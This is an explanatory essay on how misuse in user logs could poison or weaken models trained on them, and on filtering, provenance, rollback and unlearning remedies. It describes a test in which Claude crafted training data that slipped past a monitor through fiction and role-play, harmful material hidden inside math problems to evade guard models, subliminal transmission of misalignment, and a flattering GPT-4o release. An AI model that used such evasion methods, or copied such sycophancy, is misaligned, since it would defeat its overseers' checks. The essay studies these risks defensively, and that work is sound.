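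This is one of the few filtering experiments on real user logs, and its result is worrying for anyone who relies on a model to read the transcripts. It also suggests a remedy. A provider could in principle use the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in earlier work to score each conversation by how far training on it would move the next model away from refusing. Nobody seems to have tested this on misuse logs. It would also take a lot of compute, because the full method requires the model to write a new answer to every prompt.

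*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, shows that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that gives a filter nothing to find. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers, which had no visible connection to owls. They kept only lists in the right format and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, the lists came from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the copy still gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time.

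In these experiments the effect appeared only when both models had started from the same or very similar weights. Later work has found a related kind of poisoning that passes between different base models and survives very strong filters. These effects matter for interaction logs because an older model from the same company wrote most of the answers in them. If a jailbreak changes how the model behaves for the rest of a session, and the provider deletes only the forbidden answer, the innocent-looking replies around it might still carry a little of the jailbroken behaviour. This is speculation, and the effect would be weak in a pool where nearly all the other answers came from the model in its normal state. Still, dropping the whole session is an easy precaution.

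### Searching for the filter's blind spots

Balcells Obeso and colleagues tested how badly a training-data monitor could fail against a determined attacker. They had Claude produce examples meant to misalign a small research model without alerting the monitor, and let Claude practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play. The researchers note that the test deliberately favoured the attacker, since a real attacker wouldn't normally have a copy of the monitor to practise on, and that the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences.

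Ordinary misuse has no such opponent behind it, but a large pool of logs contains the results of a similar, cruder search. Millions of people try different ways of getting forbidden help, the provider removes what its detector recognises, and what it misses stays in the pool. Fiction and role-play, the monitor's weak spot, are also among the most popular ways to disguise a request. These users, though, want an answer from the current model and aren't trying to influence the next one's training. A session the detector missed would therefore usually have a much weaker effect on training than Claude's examples, which were optimised for that effect.

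Checking data in isolation has another limit. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that clean data can help a model pick up a hidden habit. A provider could therefore check a batch of logs, train a small model on that batch alone, find nothing wrong, and still get a bad result after mixing it with other data. To catch this, the provider would have to test a model trained on the final mixture.

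### A forbidden answer inside a useful session

Most filters classify each training example as a whole. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily harmless material can hide harmful material from such filters. Each of their examples combined a harmful question and its answer with ordinary school mathematics problems. Two open models built to detect harmful content, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, blocked far fewer of these mixed examples than of the same harmful questions on their own.

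The researchers then fine-tuned three small chat models on examples that each contained one mathematics problem and one harmful question. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful answers in a standard test. The last column is for a defence the researchers designed.

| Model | Trained on harmful examples alone | Trained on mixed examples | Mixed examples, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
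| Llama 2 7B | 87.8% | 42.2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 81.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5% | 91.5% | 42.0% |

Hiding the harmful part made it less effective in Llama, slightly less effective in Qwen, and no less effective in Gemma. So filter designers can't assume that hidden material is too diluted for a model to learn from.

In a variant of the experiment, An and colleagues added plain harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the training data. This made the data more like a real pool of logs, where the model has refused many plain requests and granted some disguised ones. Llama then gave harmful answers to 1.8% of plain requests, but to 85.5% of requests that came with a mathematics problem. For Gemma, the figures were below 0.1% and 91.2%.

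The researchers built these examples on purpose. An and colleagues call their attack a stress test and don't claim that it gets past every detector. Real sessions can have the same structure without anyone planning it. A coding agent might work for three hours on a legitimate-looking program and spend ten minutes on the part that steals passwords. Checking each message separately would expose a blatant step like that, but it fails when a user splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. A provider therefore needs to check individual messages and the whole session.

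Their defence filters at the level of single tokens, during training. It uses two fixed models for comparison, one with its safety training intact and one whose safety training the researchers had deliberately broken. Let $a$ be the probability that the intact model gives to the next token in a training answer, and $b$ the probability that the broken one gives to it. With the researchers' settings, their formula works out so that the token's push on the weights is multiplied by about

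$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2a}{a+b}\right).$$

The two models give ordinary text roughly similar probabilities, so the factor is close to 1 and the new model learns as usual. If the intact model gives a token a probability of 1% and the broken one gives it 50%, the factor is about 0.04, and the new model learns almost nothing from that token. Most of the suppression falls on the first words of a harmful answer, where the two models differ most.

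This is attractive for training on logs because the provider can keep the useful part of a session without judging the session as a whole. Ordinary performance also fell only slightly, with Llama's score on mathematics problems going from 40.6 to 38.1. But the defence was much weaker in some tests. When the harmless material was dialogue summaries instead of mathematics, Gemma still gave harmful answers 75.4% of the time, down from 90%. The defence also depends on the broken model having learned the relevant kinds of harm. And if a cover story is good enough to get past the intact model's safeguards, that model will also give the forbidden answer a high probability, so the factor will stay near 1 and training will proceed as normal.

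Removing every harmful example wouldn't fully protect refusals either. An and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on the dialogue summaries without adding harmful content, and it then gave harmful answers 22.1% of the time. Their defence reduced this to 2.1%. A provider that trains on user logs therefore has reason to protect its model's refusals during training, however well it has cleaned the data.

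### Removing a whole subject

A provider could remove a dangerous subject altogether instead of trying to separate good uses from bad ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something like this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had a strong reason to do so because it planned to publish the model's weights, and anyone with the weights can run the model without Moonshot's filters and train away its refusals. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the decision came amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

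Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that removing cyberattack material from the model's training lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in its post-training, which used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The remaining 48 points of improvement most likely came from the model getting better at programming and at long tasks in general, since hacking draws on the same skills. If failures were largely random, a user could also make up for the loss by trying again. With an 81% success rate, at least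 one of two independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time.

This result puts a rough limit on how much filtering misuse logs could reduce a model's hacking ability. Moonshot deliberately removed attack material, and the model still solved most of the test. A provider that deleted a few thousand misuse sessions from its logs, but kept all the legitimate programming, should expect a smaller reduction than Moonshot's. The result doesn't measure how much misuse logs add to hacking ability, because nothing in these reports suggests that the removed material came from user conversations. Deleting misuse sessions could still have a much larger benefit for the model's refusals, which a hacking test of this kind doesn't measure.

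## Tracing and withdrawing data from abusive accounts

A filter classifies a conversation by its contents, but the best evidence of misuse sometimes comes later and from elsewhere, such as a victim's complaint or something the user reveals in another chat. Suppose that in the invented case, the provider bans the user for selling stolen passwords ten days after the malware conversation. The earlier conversation now looks much more suspicious, although its text is the same. To act on this, the provider has to find the copy in its training data and work out which models were already trained on it.

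### What the provider would need to know

*Provenance* is the record of where a training example came from and what the company has done to it since. To deal with a banned account's data, the provider would need at least these details for each example:

| Record | Use after a ban |
|---|---|
| Account, or a code that stands for it | Finding the account's other examples |
| Product and plan | Checking which privacy rules applied and whether several people shared the account |
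| Model version | Testing whether the disguise that fooled that model still works on the current one |
| Source of the rating | Telling the banned user's own click from the verdict of a paid rater, a program or an AI grader |
| Enforcement status, with dates | Finding examples collected before the ban, or while the account was under suspicion |
| Training runs | Listing every model that trained on the example, and in what form |

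How far a rating can be trusted after a ban depends on its source. If a program tested the code and found that it worked, that result still holds, but the user's thumbs-up is no longer evidence of a good answer. If the thumbs-up helped train a reward model, deleting the conversation from the chatbot's own training data won't correct the reward model's scores.

One account can also represent many users. If a small company shares its chatbot's API traffic with OpenAI, its account may contain conversations from thousands of customers. Withdrawing all of the account's data because of one fraudster would mostly remove innocent people's conversations.

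OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish records of this kind, though they may well keep better ones than outsiders can see. In its policy for people without accounts, Anthropic says that how long it keeps training material depends partly on how long it needs the material "to investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". That would be hard without some record of which data went into which model, but the record might cover whole datasets rather than individual conversations.

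### When privacy removes the link

Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and says it doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects the privacy of someone who rates an answer about their health or marriage. It may also mean Anthropic has no direct way to find the conversations a banned user rated, which are the ones with an explicit positive signal.

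Unrated chats look easier to withdraw. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep chats in its training pipelines in de-identified form, but it leaves a chat out of future training if the user deletes it. *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* makes a similar promise about stored chats when a user turns training off. To keep these promises, Anthropic needs some way to find a particular user's chats, perhaps by replacing the user's ID with a code or by rebuilding each training set from the chats that still exist. Either method could also withdraw a banned user's chats, although neither page mentions doing so. The promises don't cover models that Anthropic has already trained or training runs in progress.

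OpenAI promises less, because its opt-out covers only new conversations. Deleting old ones may not help either. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules a deleted chat for erasure within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have seen, even after users delete them, because of the same kind of separation. If a provider can't find a chat that a user wants deleted, its enforcement team probably can't trace that chat to an abusive account either.

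Flagged conversations are partly an exception. In its July 2026 privacy policy, as ConductAtlas records it, Anthropic says that it separates flagged content from the user's ID to train its trust and safety models, but may re-identify the content to enforce its terms or usage policy against the user responsible. Its February 2025 policy had a nearly identical clause, and ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the September 2026 version indicates that the clause remains.

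This clause lets Anthropic identify the person behind a suspicious conversation. To withdraw a banned user's data, Anthropic would have to start from the person and find all their conversations, including those that no detector flagged. The clause's stated purpose is to enforce rules against a user, and it is unclear whether that would cover removing data from a training set. In the July version, Anthropic added a general promise not to try to re-identify de-identified data "except as permitted by law".

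Different retention periods can also make this data harder to trace. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years, their safety scores for up to seven, and de-identified training copies for up to five. If nothing links these records, in the third year Anthropic could have a safety score without the original conversation, and a training copy of that conversation with no score attached.

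A provider could try to find a de-linked copy of a banned user's chats by searching the training data for the text of the stored chats. Exact matching would fail wherever the provider had changed the text. Anthropic, for example, says it uses automated tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. Near matching would probably still work, since most of a long conversation would be unchanged. But a successful search would connect anonymous text to a person again, which the separation was meant to prevent.

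A better solution is to replace each user's ID with a random code when collecting the data, and give only the enforcement team the list that matches codes to accounts. When that team bans someone, it sends the code to the people who manage the training data, who can remove the examples without learning whose they were. None of these companies describes such a system in its help pages. It would put users' privacy at risk, because the list could leak or a court could demand it. Under EU law, data that a company can still link to a person also remains personal data, with the legal duties that involves. If one user in 10,000 is abusive, the company would keep the link for 9,999 others to be able to withdraw the data of one. Keeping the list for a few months and then destroying it seems a reasonable compromise, since it would cover most bans that come soon after the misuse.

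### Ten days and 48 checkpoints

Even perfect records don't help if the provider has already trained on the data. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint, or saved version of the model's weights, every five hours, a ban that came ten days after the misuse would leave time for

$$\frac{10 \times 24}{5} = 48$$

checkpoints. Up to 48 versions of the model could therefore include the data by the time the provider knows it should not have used it. The ten days are invented, and a version that fails Cursor's tests doesn't reach users, so the real number could be lower.

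If each of Cursor's 48 checkpoints starts from the previous one, training on the session once could change the first, and the other 47 would inherit the change, though later training might weaken it. The changed models would also write the answers that other users then accept or reject, so by the tenth day, some of the training data from honest users would be slightly different because of the banned user.

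A company that trains less often has more time to trace and withdraw data from abusive accounts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 28 days after the model's latest date of data collection. If a user misused ChatGPT on that date and OpenAI banned them ten days later, the ban would have come before the release, but possibly after the stage of training that used the conversation. OpenAI doesn't say when each stage took place, or whether it checks its data against recent bans before a launch.

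### What a provider can do before training

The simplest precaution is to wait before training on new logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider eventually bans 1,000 accounts, 500 of them within two days of the misuse, 800 within ten and 950 within 30. If it waits ten days, it can discard the data from 800 of those accounts without repairing a model. Waiting doesn't help with accounts that the provider never catches.

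For supervised fine-tuning or a reward model, a month's delay costs little. It costs much more in live training, which depends on the current model having written the answers. To learn from an older model's answer, a common correction multiplies the update by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

the probability of the answer under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Small differences multiply over a long answer. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, so a few answers can dominate the update. Companies can cap the ratio, but then they lose some of what the data could teach. A provider might instead delay only the sessions it has most reason to doubt, such as those from new accounts.

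When OpenAI built the training data for InstructGPT in 2022, it took at most 200 prompts from each user ID. It used about 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, so one account could supply no more than about 0.6% of them. OpenAI also used the IDs to split the data so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training data and the test data. It must therefore have had the IDs when it assembled the datasets, which suggests that a company can apply per-user limits before it removes the IDs.

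The right limit on prompts per account depends on whether poisoning requires a share of the data or a fixed number of examples. InstructGPT's limit of 200 is a negligible share of a pool of ten million prompts. But if 250 examples are enough, as 250 poisoned documents were for Souly and colleagues, an attacker would need only two accounts under that limit, compared with 50 under a limit of five.

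Ordinary misuse is harder to limit this way because it may consist of one or two episodes from each of thousands of people. A limit on similar text would help more when many users paste the same jailbreak from a forum. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with others, presumably to avoid repetition. The same method would remove most copies of a jailbreak that always began with the same paragraph, but it would miss a jailbreak that people put after their own request.

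A provider could also give more weight to ratings from accounts with a good history. Meta's research on trolls supports this approach for hostile feedback. Anthropic's promise not to combine feedback with a user's other conversations would seem to rule it out, unless the company calculated the weight before separating the feedback from the account. The weighting also wouldn't help against a criminal using a stolen account, because the account would still have its previous owner's good history.

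### Going back to an earlier model

The fastest remedy for a bad model already in use is to roll back to an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o because people noticed how it behaved, without having to trace anything to a particular account.

Rollback removes the effects of the data completely if the earlier version never trained on it. In the live example, the provider would have to return to the checkpoint from before the misuse and lose ten days of learning from everyone else. That loss would be far out of proportion to the harm from one password thief, whose sessions would be a tiny part of billions of tokens and would probably have no measurable effect. Rollback would make more sense after a coordinated campaign.

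The provider could then retrain from the earlier checkpoint without the abusive data. For a model trained on a fixed dataset, this fully removes the data's influence, and it is fairly affordable if the data entered only a late stage of training. If the data also went into pre-training, which Anthropic's policy allows, starting again would be far more expensive. In live training, retraining can't fully recreate what would have happened without the abusive user, because honest users responded to answers from the models running at the time, and nobody knows how they would have responded to different answers.

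A provider has a reason to withdraw the data even when it can't justify retraining the current model. Anthropic says it may reuse training material for newer versions of its models, so an example that stays in the collection can influence later models too.

### Unlearning and further training

*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the effect of particular training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. In a simple version, developers train the model to make those examples less likely, while also training it on ordinary data so that it doesn't forget other things.

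In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024; conference version 2025), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget. This suggests that knowing which examples to remove wouldn't be enough by itself to repair a model.

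Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a method that takes more compute. They first suppressed an unwanted ability in a model, then added random noise to a copy of its weights and trained the copy to imitate the suppressed model's answers. The copy should then learn the behavior in those answers without the hidden ability. It resisted attempts to restore the ability about as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That is still far too much compute to repeat after every ban. The method also removes a whole skill, such as arithmetic in one of their tests, rather than the influence of one account. If a model learned nothing new about programming from the malware user's sessions, there would be no separate skill to remove.

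More safety training is the obvious remedy for weakened refusals, and it doesn't require the provider to identify the abusive account. But it can hide a problem without removing it, as happened with Sanderson and colleagues' dormant backdoor. A provider that relied on it would need to keep testing the model with the disguise that had got requests past its refusals, using new wordings and agent tasks as well as chat.

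### Tracing a behaviour to its source

The provider could also start from a bad behaviour rather than a banned account. For example, it could notice a new tendency to accept users' claims that they test security systems, and look for the training examples that caused it. This is called *data attribution*, and it could reveal abusive accounts that the provider never banned.

*Influence functions* are a standard approach. They estimate how much a behaviour would change if the company had trained without one example:

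$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

Here $f$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of complying with a test prompt, and $\Delta f$ is its estimated change when example $z$ is removed from a training set of $n$ examples. The model's loss on $z$ is $L$. The gradient of $f$ shows which weights affect the behaviour, and the gradient of $L$ shows which weights affect the loss on $z$. $H$ describes how the average loss curves as the weights change, which determines how far removing $z$ would move them. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to use rough approximations.

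Influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model, often don't work well. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most of the settings tested. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) did much better with *MAGIC*, which predicted the effect of removing training examples almost perfectly in small-scale experiments. It calculates influence by working backwards through the entire training run, so the company would need records detailed enough to replay that run exactly, including the order of the examples. The method also takes too much compute to use routinely on the largest models.

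Searching for matching text needs much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool for the fully open OLMo models, takes seconds to find passages in a model's output that also appear word for word in its training data. This would help if a model reproduced part of somebody's malware, but it wouldn't show why a model had started complying with requests that come with a cover story, because the new answers needn't share any wording with the log.

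For a large group of suspicious accounts, a direct experiment might be more informative. The provider could train two smaller models, one with the group's data and one without it, and compare their refusals. It should keep the rest of the data the same in both, since clean data can strengthen a hidden behavior. No company has published such a comparison for banned accounts.

### How a habit could pass on without the logs

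Deleting a conversation from every dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it, and companies use older models to produce training data for newer ones. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it generated synthetic data with models including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It also used specialised internal models and models from other companies, which it doesn't name. The synthetic data may include examples for following instructions, reasoning, coding and safety.

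OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so it shouldn't have inherited an older model's weights. It could still have learned behavior from older models through the synthetic data. If misuse logs had made GPT-5.5 slightly too trusting, some of the answers it wrote would reflect that, and a model trained to imitate them could become too trusting as well. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations, so the older models probably did learn from user logs. Nothing in the summary shows that they learned anything harmful from those logs or passed it on.

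To use invented figures, suppose GPT-5.5 wrote a million examples, 1% of which involved a claim about the user's authority that it couldn't check. If training on the abusive accounts' logs had raised its rate of wrongly accepting such claims by five percentage points, the data would contain 500 extra examples of misplaced trust. None of them would contain text from those logs, so deleting the logs wouldn't affect them.

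Training a new model on an older model's outputs is probably less likely to pass on help with malware, since a company has little reason to have the older model answer disguised malware requests except for safety training, where it would presumably check the answers carefully. A general habit, such as accepting excuses, could more plausibly be passed on because it can appear in ordinary work. Subliminal learning could transmit even a habit that isn't visible in the outputs, though probably only between closely related models.

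To trace abusive data through synthetic examples, a provider would have to record which model wrote each example and which logs that model was trained on. It could then test the older model for the suspected behavior before using its answers, or regenerate them with a version trained without the abusive data. For models it got from other companies, OpenAI would also need those companies' records of their own users.
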